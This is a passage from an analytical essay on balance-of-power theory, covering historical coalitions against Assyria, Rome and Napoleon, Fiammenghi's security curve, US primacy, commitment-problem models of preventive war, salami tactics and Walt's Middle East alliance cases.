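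A coalition against Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, succeeded at first but did not last. In 853 BC the kings of Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller states fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar in Syria. He claimed victory but went home, and had to return in 849, 848 and 845. The coalition held for about a decade but broke up after the king of Damascus died. By 841 Israel was paying tribute and Damascus was fighting alone.

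Assyria then had a long period of revolts and weak kings, so Syria's independence probably owed as much to Assyrian troubles as to the alliance. Tiglath-Pileser III, who took the throne in 745, made conquest more valuable to Assyria. Earlier kings had mostly collected tribute and left local rulers in place, but he turned conquered kingdoms into provinces under his own governors and moved large populations across the empire. A later king took chariot crews from defeated Israel into his own army.

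Kaufman and colleagues use "cumulativity of power" to mean how well a state can turn what it conquers into the means for further conquest. It depends on administration as much as on soldiers. Where cumulativity is high, the leader's share of power can jump after each victory while its rivals lose strength. Rivals could in principle copy the leader's methods, as Waltz expects, but officials and nobles who would lose from such reforms have good reason to block them.

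Some of Assyria's neighbours saw the danger. Urartu, a mountain kingdom to the north, backed several Syrian states against Assyria in 743 and lost. Yet when Damascus and Israel attacked Judah a few years later, the king of Judah appealed to Assyria for help. Assyria destroyed Damascus in 732 and Israel about ten years after that, and by 671 its army was in Egypt.

An effective coalition formed only after a civil war and disputes over the throne had exhausted Assyria, which was too late for the states that had already disappeared. The Babylonians and the Medes, a people from Iran, took the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. Kaufman and colleagues say balance-of-power theory would predict that a coalition would form once Assyria weakened, since opposition should revive as a dominant state loses the ability to enforce its position.

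Rome overcame two or arguably three coalitions on its way to dominance, according to *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), an essay on the historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP. The first was in the Third Samnite War, when the Samnites, a people of the southern Apennines, joined with Gauls, Etruscans and Umbrians in 295 BC. The Romans sent a force to raid Etruria, the Etruscans and Umbrians went home to defend it, and Rome beat the Samnites and Gauls at Sentinum.

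The Greek king Pyrrhus came to Italy in 280 BC to help the city of Tarentum and gathered several of Rome's southern enemies. Hannibal tried something similar after 218 BC. He killed perhaps 50,000 Romans and their allies at Cannae and won over Capua, Syracuse and Macedon, but most of central Italy stayed with Rome.

Rome's advantage was mainly in manpower, which it had built up over more than a century through what looked like ordinary local wars. When it defeated an Italian community, it usually made the people citizens or allies, and it asked the allies for soldiers rather than taxes. The Greek historian Polybius reported that in 225 BC the Romans and their allies had more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry able to bear arms. His totals may be too high, but no opponent could replace its losses on anything like that scale.

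Shortly before 200 BC, the kings of Macedon and Syria reportedly agreed to divide the overseas possessions of Egypt, whose king was a child. Rhodes and Pergamum, two middling Greek powers in the Aegean, asked Rome for help against Macedon. They were balancing against a nearby threat, and they chose a stronger partner because it was further away. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as a constant danger, because distance makes the most powerful state look safe. Rome defeated Macedon in 197 and Syria in 190, with Greek help both times. After a third war with Macedon, Rome abolished the kingdom in 168, then ruined much of Rhodes's trade by opening a duty-free port at Delos.

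An estimate of Rome's share of power in 200 BC would probably have warned the Rhodians if they had counted the western Mediterranean as part of their own system. They seem to have compared Macedon with Syria and Egypt, which made Rome look like a useful outsider. In Europe, such outsiders helped preserve the balance of power. Russia and the United States joined the system from its edges and helped defeat states that were trying to dominate its center. America in 1917 differed from Rome in 200 BC partly because an ocean separated it from Europe and partly because several states remained strong after the war.

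The eight systems may also exaggerate how often balances fail, since the systems with good records tend to be ones that a great empire conquered and wrote about. A wider survey in the same group's book covers more than forty systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press (2019), it found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common, with Europe an exception because no single power came to dominate it. This result counts against both the theory that balance should appear everywhere and the view that domination is inevitable.

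Some theorists have responded by weakening the theory's claims. Nexon thought a weak variant might survive. But in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post on his own review essay, he explains that the pressures Waltz described would then no longer lead to the outcomes Waltz predicted from them.

### The security curve

Fiammenghi tries to account for both balances of power and empires. He starts from Waltz's remark that too much weakness may invite an attack and too much strength may prompt other states to arm and unite. He turns this into a curve in which a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, rises, falls, and then rises again as its share of power grows.

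At first, growth helps both the state and its allies. A weak state has little to offer an ally and cannot bargain as an equal. As it grows, it becomes a better partner, and its enemies find that organising against it is more trouble than the threat justifies.

Once their side is strong enough to deter an attack, the allies begin to have doubts, because more strength does little for them but gives the leading partner more control over them. Some leave, and neutral states begin to take sides too as they consider what will happen if one side wins outright. Eventually the new enemies outweigh the added strength, and further growth makes the state less safe. This point is the security threshold. Fiammenghi borrows Levy and Thompson's one-third share of power as a first estimate, at least for continental Europe, and admits that it is rather arbitrary.

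If the state keeps gaining power, it may reach a point where no coalition can beat it, which Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold. The others then submit because opposition is useless, and the state again grows safer with every gain. In theory the threshold is a 50 percent share of power. But coalitions waste effort, as William Wohlforth had argued, so Fiammenghi sets it at about 45 percent, a figure Thompson had used to describe a nearly unipolar system.

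| Share of power | What growth does to the state's safety | Five-actor case |
|---|---|---|
| Below a third | Raises it | Years 0 and 1 |
| A third to 45 percent | Lowers it | Years 2 to 7 |
| Above 45 percent | Raises it again | From year 8 |

On these numbers, the four smaller actors have about six years to act. Fiammenghi puts little weight on whether the rising power grew by conquest or by building factories, and expects opposition in either case, though not with certainty.

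Fiammenghi also thinks scholars should judge a rising state by how safe it ends up and not by how many states balanced against it, just as an analyst judges a firm by its profits and not by the number of goods it sold. By this standard, France was safer in 1740, when it was merely strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest state in Europe. Germany was safer in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's treaties, than in 1908, when it had much greater resources.

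These comparisons illustrate the curve but don't test it, because Germany changed in ways other than growth between 1887 and 1908. A new emperor dismissed Bismarck, let the treaty with Russia lapse, and built a fleet aimed at Britain. With the same growth but Bismarck's caution, Germany might have kept Russia's friendship for another decade. Fiammenghi also gives no shares of power for any of the four dates, so nobody can place them on the curve.

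The curve explains ambition better than Waltz's theory does. If a bid for hegemony always fails, a sensible state should stop at the first peak, as Britain did after 1815 when it took no territory on the continent and kept its freedom to change sides. But a state that stops there can always lose its place to a newcomer, a danger that ends once a state passes the absolute threshold. Fiammenghi therefore thinks it can be rational to accept several dangerous years to get past that threshold, and he considers Napoleon's attempt very risky but not irrational.

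A state in the dangerous stretch between the two thresholds can try to keep others from uniting against it by hiding its aims, appealing to them through a shared ideology, or paying them. The payments have to grow as its share of power rises above the first threshold, because the others have more and more reason to unite. Once it passes the absolute threshold, the payments can shrink again.

Napoleon's neighbours could accept rewards for good behaviour as long as both sides expected the exchange to continue. But a rising power that will soon be unbeatable has no reason to keep rewarding its rivals once it is. Rivals who foresee this should take the rewards and turn on the rising power before then, or refuse them from the start. Fiammenghi concludes that an ambitious state may do better to spend its resources on growing. That is probably too pessimistic about bribery, since many governments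 accepted offers from Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler without looking that far ahead.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States far more powerful than any other state, and for at least two decades no great power formed an alliance against it. Christopher Layne forecast in 1993 that other great powers would rise in opposition. In 2006 he wrote that such predictions were "obviously" wrong, but he still thought the reasoning behind them was sound and suggested that China's rise might gradually be confirming it.

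Fiammenghi explains the missing coalition by the third stretch of his curve: the United States had already passed the absolute threshold, so opposing it was pointless. Nobody had stopped it on the way up, he argues, because the Soviet Union had roughly balanced it for decades. The United States then passed the threshold when the Soviet Union fell apart, which no one had planned. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth had made a similar argument in their book *World Out of Balance*. A 2011 journal issue about the book, also titled *World Out of Balance*, reports their view that Washington could push hard for changes to the international system without provoking a counter-coalition.

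Levy and Thompson would not expect a coalition against America at any share of power, because it is a sea power, far from the other great powers and more interested in markets than in their land. Walt's theory, which explains coalitions by threat, gives much the same answer. The journal issue also mentions that European governments wanted to save money. Their defence spending fell after the Cold War, and an American guarantee made it easier to spend less.

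Fiammenghi expects rivalry to return as soon as the American lead shrinks, while Levy and Thompson expect little change unless the United States starts to threaten territory. How far the lead has shrunk depends heavily on how one measures it.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share of world military spending at 47 percent in 2003 and 37 percent in 2024. Among the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Britain, France and Japan alone, the American share in 2024 was about 57 percent. If one counts soldiers, as Levy and Thompson did for Europe, China and India both rank ahead of the United States. Depending on the measure, the United States is below the first threshold, between the two, or past both. Comparing budgets also overstates American strength relative to China's, because a Chinese soldier or ship costs much less than an American one.

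By 2024 there were signs that some states were uniting against the United States and others were joining it. Defense Priorities (2024), from the think tank that also published McCallion's explainer, argues that the pursuit of primacy unites America's adversaries and discourages its allies from defending themselves. Russia and China had grown much closer but had not promised to fight for each other. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty that June. Finland and Sweden had joined NATO in the previous fifteen months because they feared Russia, putting more of Europe on the stronger side.

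This looks more like Levy and Thompson's pattern than Fiammenghi's. The states that moved against the United States had territorial quarrels with it or its allies, and the rest mostly moved closer or stayed put. The curve fits even less well if the right figure is 37 percent, because the United States should then have been in its most dangerous stretch. A defender could choose 57 percent instead and say that opposition was still useless, but the figure would have to be chosen before the result is known. Otherwise no result could count against the curve.

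### Soft balancing

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, in separate articles of 2005, argued that other powers had responded with "soft balancing", which was too mild to show up in a list of alliances. Pape used the term for efforts to delay or frustrate American military plans through diplomacy, institutions and economic policy, without challenging American military strength. The main example was the Iraq war of 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising it, and the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey, so the United States could not open the northern front it had planned.

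Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same journal issue. They accepted that governments had obstructed the United States but doubted that American power was the reason. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had just won a close election in which opposition to the war helped him. Russia sold weapons to China and nuclear technology to Iran because its arms and nuclear industries needed customers. European governments planned a joint military force for crises in which the Americans stayed out. These governments would probably have acted the same way if the United States had been much weaker.

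Kaufman and colleagues report a related complaint by Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, who found soft balancing "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". If every disagreement counts as balancing, the term no longer explains anything.

I think the critics have the stronger argument, at least about the threshold, because nothing the governments did stopped the invasion or changed the distribution of power. Still, some governments did say that they disliked American dominance as such. Kaufman and colleagues quote Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, who said in 1999 that French policy aimed at a world with several poles. That wish might turn into an alliance if forming one became easier. One test is whether governments that obstructed the United States in 2003 later armed or allied against it. Russia did, but France and Germany did not, whatever they came to think of American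 policy in 2025.

### Fixing the two thresholds

The absolute threshold depends on how much of their strength the other states bring to the fight. Let *s* be the rising power's share, so that the others together hold 1 − *s*. If a fraction *e* of their strength reaches the battlefield on the coalition's side, the coalition outweighs the rising power when *e*(1 − *s*) > *s*, or equivalently when *s* < *e*/(1 + *e*).

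| Part of the others' strength that fights | Share beyond which the coalition loses |
|---|---|
| All of it | 50% |
| 82% | 45% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 20% |

Fiammenghi's 45 percent is therefore right only if the others lose no more than about a fifth of their strength to neutrality, poor coordination and mistrust. That is optimistic, since most of the coalitions against Napoleon did worse, as did the six kingdoms that Qin conquered one by one. If the coalition can use only half of the others' strength, it loses once the rising power holds a third of the total, the share at which Levy and Thompson found that coalitions begin to form. A rising power could then go straight from being too weak to provoke a coalition to being too strong for one to stop, and any state that joined it along the way would make *e* smaller for the rest.

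European history can't show where the upper threshold lies, because no state there stayed above it. The evidence has to come from places such as Rome, Assyria and Qin, or from the long period when China's East Asian neighbours accepted its dominance. For these cases, historians can sometimes estimate population or farmland, but seldom year by year and almost never for the losing side.

The most useful data for estimating the lower threshold would be each state's yearly share of resources in peacetime, on several measures, and the date when other governments began to plan against it. Cabinet papers and staff talks often show that this planning began years before a treaty. The data would also need to include states whose share passed a third without provoking a coalition, such as the United States in the Americas around 1900, because a list of famous coalitions leaves them out.

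The most useful figure for the upper threshold is *e*, which covers how many troops each ally promised, how many it sent, and when. Such records exist for the wars against Napoleon, including the subsidies Britain paid for each contingent. For Sentinum we have only the accounts of Roman and Greek writers, who disagree widely even about how many men the coalition had.

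## Whether slow growth avoids opposition

In the five-actor case, the rising power grows from 30 to 50 percent of all resources in ten years, or two points a year. Its opponents have their best chance while its share is between one third, where Levy and Thompson found that coalitions begin to form, and 45 percent, where Fiammenghi thinks they stop being useful. The rising power crosses that range in about six years. It would take 14 months at ten points a year and 29 years at 0.4 points a year.

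It isn't obvious which pace of growth is safest for a rising power. A country that doubles its army in a year frightens its neighbours, gives their governments a reason to meet, and gives ministers evidence to show parliaments reluctant to pay for more soldiers. Growth of 0.4 points a year never produces such a moment. Because waiting one more year makes almost no difference, a government can keep putting off a decision for thirty years.

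But slow growth also gives other states time to notice it, build up their armies and make peace with old enemies. France and Russia, which both had reason to fear Germany, took about two and a half years to go from a first political understanding in 1891 to a military alliance. A rising power that gained ten points a year, or grew even faster, as some writers expect after advanced AI, might become unbeatable before its opponents could form an alliance.

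### Promises that a stronger actor can break

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a government that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. A government facing such a rival may choose preventive war, fighting now because it would be in a worse position later.

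Suppose a rising power and a defender dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize from then on, and each side takes a one-time loss of 0.05. The rising power would win a war in the first period with probability 0.2 and a war in the second with probability 0.2 + Δ, where Δ is the size of its rise.

If the defender fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.55. If it waits, it gets at most the whole prize, worth 1, in this period. In the next period the riser will accept no less than the 0.2 + Δ − 0.05 it expects from fighting, so the defender keeps at most 0.85 − Δ. Waiting therefore brings the defender at most 1.85 − Δ in total, which is less than 1.55 whenever Δ is above 0.3.

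| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Riser's chance of winning in the second period | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What the riser can insist on in the second period | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Most the defender can get by waiting | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| What the defender expects from war now | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Defender's choice | War | Peace |

When Δ is 0.1, the riser has so little to gain by waiting that the defender must also give it 0.10 in the first period to keep it from fighting at once. This lowers the defender's best total from 1.75 to 1.65.

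With Δ at 0.5, the war leaves the two sides a total of 1.90 instead of 2. Both would be better off if the defender got 1.6 over the two periods and the riser 0.4. But the defender can take only 1 in the first period, so it would have to collect the other 0.6 in the second. By then the riser can expect 0.65 from a war, so it has no reason to settle for 0.4.

In 1914, some German leaders thought a war with Russia would be harder to win if they waited. Russia had adopted a large programme to expand its army and expected to complete it around 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that spring that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning influenced Germany's decisions in July. Russia had been growing for decades, but Moltke was alarmed by a specific expansion that would be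 complete within a few years.

### The same rise in smaller steps

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalises the example to two sides that divide a stream of benefits over many periods. Either side can fight to lock in an expected share, but fighting destroys part of the stream. The bargaining surplus is what remains after each side receives as much as it could expect from war. Powell shows that peace breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

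If war destroys a fraction *d* of the stream of benefits, and both sides care about next year almost as much as this year, they fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the one-year increase in the riser's chance of winning. When war destroys a tenth of the stream, Δ has to be more than about 0.11. A rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in one year is far above that limit, but the same rise spread over ten years, at 0.05 a year, never reaches it.

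Staying under the limit each year may not be enough, because a defender can look more than one year ahead. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year forever, and both sides value each year 5 percent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 20 today. War destroys a tenth of it. A defender that fights at the start has a 0.8 chance of winning the remaining 18, so fighting then has an expected value of 14.4.

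| Time the riser takes to go from 0.2 to 0.7 | Gain per year | Most the defender can get by waiting | Defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 8.0 | War |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 10.3 | War |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 12.5 | War |
| 25 years | 0.02 | 15.7 | Peace |

In the 25-year case, the defender can keep the entire prize for about ten years and then hand over a slowly growing part of it, just enough each year to keep the riser from fighting. This works because the worst losses are so far off that they count for little today, but in the ten-year case they come too soon to be discounted so heavily. The outcome changes when the rise takes sixteen or seventeen years.

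A fast rise can therefore bring war where a slow rise of the same size would not, but only if the defender cares sufficiently less about the distant future. If it valued each year 1 percent less than the one before, it would attack in the 25-year case too, because a very patient defender responds mainly to how strong the rising power will become, not how quickly.

These models have only two actors, and the defender can resist only by attacking. Most governments would rather arm or find allies. Savic and Shirkey extend the argument to these responses, and claim that all balancing results from commitment problems. If a rising power could bind itself never to use its new strength against its neighbours, they would accept the promise and save the money. Balancing costs much less than war, so on this reasoning it should begin at smaller shifts in power. But allies have to keep paying for it every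 year, whereas victory in a war can end the threat.

Savic and Shirkey also conclude that states more often put off balancing than pass the buck to others. Slow growth makes delay easier. A government that waits a year uses up about a sixth of the coalition's best chance if the rising power gains two points a year, but a thirtieth if it gains 0.4 points.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance post about a paper by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argues that few power shifts are big and quick enough to make war likely. Economic growth is usually too slow. The United States, for example, never treated the gradual rise of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s as a threat to its security. But both were American allies with American troops on their soil, so even rapid growth would probably have worried Washington little.

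Nuclear weapons can change a country's position almost immediately. Savic and Shirkey use Iran as an example of the commitment problem, because once it could build a bomb, it would have trouble convincing anyone that it never would. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment programme in 2015, but the United States left the agreement three years later. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

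Another drawback of slow growth is that a long rivalry is expensive for both sides. Powell shows that a state may attack even when it could deter its opponent for ever, because deterrence costs too much. If deterrence costs a state 15 percent of the prize every year, and a war it is sure to win would destroy 10 percent, the war is cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Neither happened, which suggests that the burden was lighter than he feared or that a war would have been much more costly.

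### One slice at a time

A rising power can also keep its steps small on purpose. The American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling explained this approach, known as salami tactics, in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in. Then it stands up, which puts no more of it in the water than before, and then it wades. Before long it is swimming, and the parents are telling it not to go out of sight.

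The parents could have objected at any point, but no single step seemed worth a quarrel. Likewise, if two of the smaller actors in the five-actor case could stop the rise by giving up three points each, neither would do so to save the half point it loses in a single year.

Fearon found that a defender that gives way to a rising power little by little need not be short-sighted. In his 1996 model, as Powell describes it, the riser demands a little territory in each round, and more territory makes it stronger. The defender knows where this is leading, but it never fights as long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength.

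Suppose the land is worth 1 a year, or 20 in total at the same 5 percent discount as before, and a war would cost the defender 2. Each side's chance of winning equals the share of the land it holds. Postponing the war by a year saves the defender 5 percent of 2, or 0.1, so each year the riser can take land worth 0.1, half a percent of the total, without leaving the defender worse off than if it had fought. Starting from an even split, the riser would hold nine tenths after eighty years. The last tenth would then be worth no more to the defender than the war would cost, so the riser could demand all of it.

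The defender fights only if taking one slice of territory brings a jump in the riser's strength, as a mountain pass or a line of forts might. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He adds that if war destroys a fixed part of the prize, only a fairly large jump makes war certain. A careful riser would leave such places until late, or take them when the other states were busy.

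In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2018) compares the choices of a state that wants its neighbour's territory with those of an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless he hands it over (coercion), or snatch it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. Altman calls the last option a fait accompli, meaning a limited gain that a state takes without permission in the hope that the other side will accept the loss.

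Altman counted 36 attempts to seize islands since 1918, or 28 excluding repeats. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to take whole countries became rarer after the Second World War, but attempts to take part of one remained common. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, reports 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945 attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a lot of land, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

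Larger seizures have met much stronger opposition. Iraq took all of Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition of more than thirty countries drove it out within seven months. April Glaspie, the American ambassador in Baghdad, said afterwards that nobody had expected Iraq to take the whole country. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments responded with fairly mild sanctions. When it tried to take Kyiv in 2022, they sent Ukraine tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons.

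That is decent evidence that small seizures rarely provoke a coalition. It is weaker evidence about whether a power can become dominant this way, since most of these places added almost nothing to the strength of the state that took them. States also choose targets that nobody is likely to defend, so a third country's failure to help over an uninhabited island is a poor guide to what it would do over a province. According to the Dickey Center, Altman traces many land grabs to a government's image, domestic politics or the ambitions of army officers. Seizures made for those reasons are not part of a plan to expand gradually.

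Faits accomplis can also lead to fighting. By 2018 nuclear powers had fought each other twice, China and the Soviet Union over a river island in 1969 and India and Pakistan over mountain posts at Kargil in 1999. Altman suggests stationing a few soldiers in the places a rival might grab, as the Western allies did in Berlin. The rival then can't take even a small place without killing someone, which makes the grab a much more serious act. He warns that sending the soldiers can itself provoke a crisis.

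### Leaders who look a few years ahead

A slow rise is safer when other governments give little weight to the future, and the American political scientist David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that they usually do. They can oppose a rising power early, when doing so takes few resources but the threat may never arrive, or wait until the threat is clear and opposing it takes many more.

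Edelstein thinks most leaders put off deciding whether to oppose a rising power, because trade and investment bring immediate gains and other dangers are more pressing. The delay helps the rising power grow faster. Cooperation tends to end when the long-term threat starts to seem near, so a rising power benefits from keeping its opponents focused on the next few years.

One of his cases is the United States before 1914. Paul Bairoch, an economic historian, estimated each country's share of the world's manufacturing output.

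| Year | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 7.2% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 14.7% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 23.6% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 32.0% | 13.6% | 14.8% |

The speed of a country's growth can't fully explain whether others unite against it. The United States gained almost half a point a year for half a century without facing an opposing alliance, while Germany gained less than a fifth of a point a year and did face one. Americans were slow to turn their output into soldiers. In the mid-1890s the US army had about 25,000 men, fewer than the armies of some smaller European countries.

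The American Civil War gave the European powers a good opportunity to stop the rise of the United States. In the autumn of 1862 the British cabinet discussed offering to mediate between North and South but decided against it. Mediation would probably have led to recognising the South as a separate country. French troops were in Mexico from 1862 but left by early 1867, partly under American pressure. In 1902 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, regretted that Britain hadn't used the civil war to reduce American power, writing that "two such chances are not given to a nation".

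By then Britain was giving way in one dispute after another. In December 1895 President Cleveland announced that the United States would itself determine the border between Venezuela and British Guiana and would defend the result. Britain agreed to arbitration and received most of the disputed land. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada, and by 1906 the last regular British garrisons had left Canada.

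European powers came closest to a joint front against the United States in April 1898, shortly before the Spanish-American War. The ambassadors of six powers, including Britain, Germany, France and Russia, gave President McKinley a polite joint appeal for peace. Some of the ambassadors wanted to send a stronger one, but their governments dropped the idea. The United States won the war in under four months and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

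Edelstein's account fits much of this. British investors had put money into American railways for decades, and by 1914 about a fifth of Britain's overseas investment was in the United States. Each American demand was also small. Britain had no canal to share, and few people in London cared about the Alaskan coast.

Salisbury's letter is harder to explain by short-sightedness, because he understood where the American rise was heading and still made concessions. He thought it was too late to stop that rise. His government also had more urgent worries. Weeks after Cleveland's message, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boers in southern Africa on defeating a raid from British territory. Britain nearly fought France over the Sudan in 1898, was at war with the Boers from 1899 to 1902, and feared a Russian advance towards India throughout.

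In his 2017 dissertation, *The Preemptive Paradox*, Treistman argues that established powers seldom try to stop a rising one because their existing rivals can hurt them sooner. He points to Prussia in the mid-eighteenth century, which Austria and Russia tried to hold back while Britain and France were mainly concerned with each other. Another example is Japan, which Britain helped to modernise and Russia opposed.

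Every state in these comparisons faced the same rising power, so the speed of its rise can't explain why their responses differed. Nearby states with interests in the same territory resisted, while distant ones with other enemies didn't. Treisman's explanation overlaps with Edelstein's, since a government with a pressing enemy has reason to think about the near future. But Treisman's doesn't assume that leaders are careless about the distant future.

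Distance explains well why France, Germany and Russia left the United States alone. It explains Britain's behaviour less well, because Canada shared a border of several thousand miles with the United States that Britain had little hope of defending. A strong neighbour usually causes more alarm, but Canada's vulnerability also gave Britain a reason to stay on good terms with the Americans.

Britain's form of government may have mattered too. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), by Schweller, argues that declining authoritarian states have often fought preventive wars, while no democracy had started one. If so, the United States would have been safe from a British attack however fast it grew. The claim looks weaker since 2003, when the American government defended its invasion of Iraq partly as a way to stop a future threat. It also can't explain why autocratic Russia and Germany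 didn't act against the United States, though their distance from it can.

### How long coalitions took to form

The other famous rises differ considerably in speed, and the dates of the alliances against them roughly show how fast opponents can move. "Start" means the year when the rise became hard to miss.

| Rising power | Start | First alliance of strong states against it | Alliance that finally checked it |
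|---|---|---|---|
| France under Louis XIV | 1667 | 1668 | 1689, renewed in 1701 |
| Prussia under Frederick the Great | 1740 | 1746 | None; the alliance of 1757 failed |
| France after the Revolution | 1792 | 1792 | 1813 |
| Germany after unification | 1871 | 1894 | 1907, joined by the United States in 1917 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933 | 1935 | 1941 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1949 |
| United States | about 1860 | None by 1914 | None by 1914 |

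When a rising power attacked or occupied another state, the first alliance against it usually formed within a few years. Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667, and England, the Dutch and Sweden allied the next year to stop him. Frederick seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, and Austria and Russia agreed on a defensive alliance in 1746. After 1871 Germany grew for two decades without attacking another European state, and France and Russia took 23 years to ally. The evidence that slow growth delays opposition could therefore also be explained by the growth being peaceful.

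An alliance strong enough to win took much longer to form, over twenty years in three of the cases. In the five-actor case, a rising power growing at the usual two points a year would pass 45 percent in the eighth year. Only the alliance against the Soviet Union formed clearly sooner than that, and its leader, the United States, was stronger than the Soviet Union from the beginning.

Nazi Germany comes closest to having risen too fast for its opponents to stop it. Its military spending went from about 1 percent of national income in 1933 to nearly a fifth in 1938. France and the Soviet Union signed a pact in 1935 but never made the military arrangements it needed, and by the summer of 1940 Germany dominated the continent west of the Soviet border. Germany had risen too fast for its neighbours, but the great size and distance of the Soviet Union and the United States gave them time to arm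 before Hitler went to war with both.

No two rising powers have been alike in distance, army and conduct but grown at different rates, which makes the effect of speed harder to judge. Comparing several responses to the same rise, as with Prussia and Japan, can help, but it holds speed constant. Researchers would need to compare one rising power before and after its growth sped up, while its conduct stayed much the same.

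Researchers would also need to know what other governments expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that the theory is about leaders' beliefs about future power, which figures for actual power don't measure. Intelligence forecasts might measure them. A researcher could find cases where a government sharply raised its estimate of a rival's future strength, and check whether it then armed or looked for allies sooner than governments that had watched a rival reach the same level gradually. In 1909, for example, the British Admiralty warned that Germany might have as many as 21 modern battleships by 1912, and Parliament funded eight new ones for Britain in a single year, though Germany turned out to have far fewer than 21.

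## How perceived intentions change the response

In 1907, two years before the British naval scare over how many battleships Germany could build, two British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office reviewed German conduct since the 1880s in a memorandum that January. He thought Germany was either consciously aiming at domination or drifting without a clear plan. He concluded that Britain should respond to both in the same way, because a Germany that grew strong by drifting would be just as dangerous. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the ministry's senior official, went through the same quarrels and found much less malice in them. He remarked that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a gouty giant that screams whenever anyone comes near its toes.

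If Walt was right that perceived intentions are one of four sources of threat, a rising power may gain a great deal by seeming harmless, but it gains little if Crowe was right.

### Egypt and its neighbours, 1955–1979

Walt tested his theory mainly on the Middle East. His 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliances*, covers 36 alliances there, which involved 86 decisions by individual governments. He counted informal security arrangements as well as treaties (Slantchev, 2001). He used the diplomatic record to determine each government's motives, and above all whether it had sided with or against the state that threatened it. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. The exceptions were mostly small states without useful allies, as his theory predicted.

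Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser illustrates Walt's argument. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, an alliance with Britain and Turkey, and tried to lead the Arab states. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt. Jordan joined them mainly because Nasser could stir up Jordanians against their king, which looks more like bandwagoning.

Nasser's success then frightened his partners. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with Egypt and turned to Iraq, the state they had just helped to isolate. When Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, Jordan and Iraq formed a federation of their own. By 1962 Egypt had lost nearly all its friends because of its propaganda against Arab monarchies and against the Syrians who had left the union.

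Egypt's army was no stronger in 1957 than in 1955, and had just lost a war to Israel in the Sinai. Its neighbours were reacting to Nasser's popularity and to what they thought he would do with it. He wanted Arab unity under Egyptian leadership, which would have required every other Arab government to give up some of its independence. Slantchev reports Walt's broader finding that an ideology divides its followers when it calls for a single leader. Monarchies could share a belief in monarchy without threatening one another.

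After Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, Egypt stopped trying to dominate the Arab world, and cooperation became easier. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together, with Saudi support. That fits Walt's theory, but Egypt had also lost much of its army, so a theory based on power alone would also predict that its neighbours would fear it less.

### Four countries on the edge of Asia

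Walt's study of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan contains better comparisons, because in two of them power and alarm moved in opposite directions.

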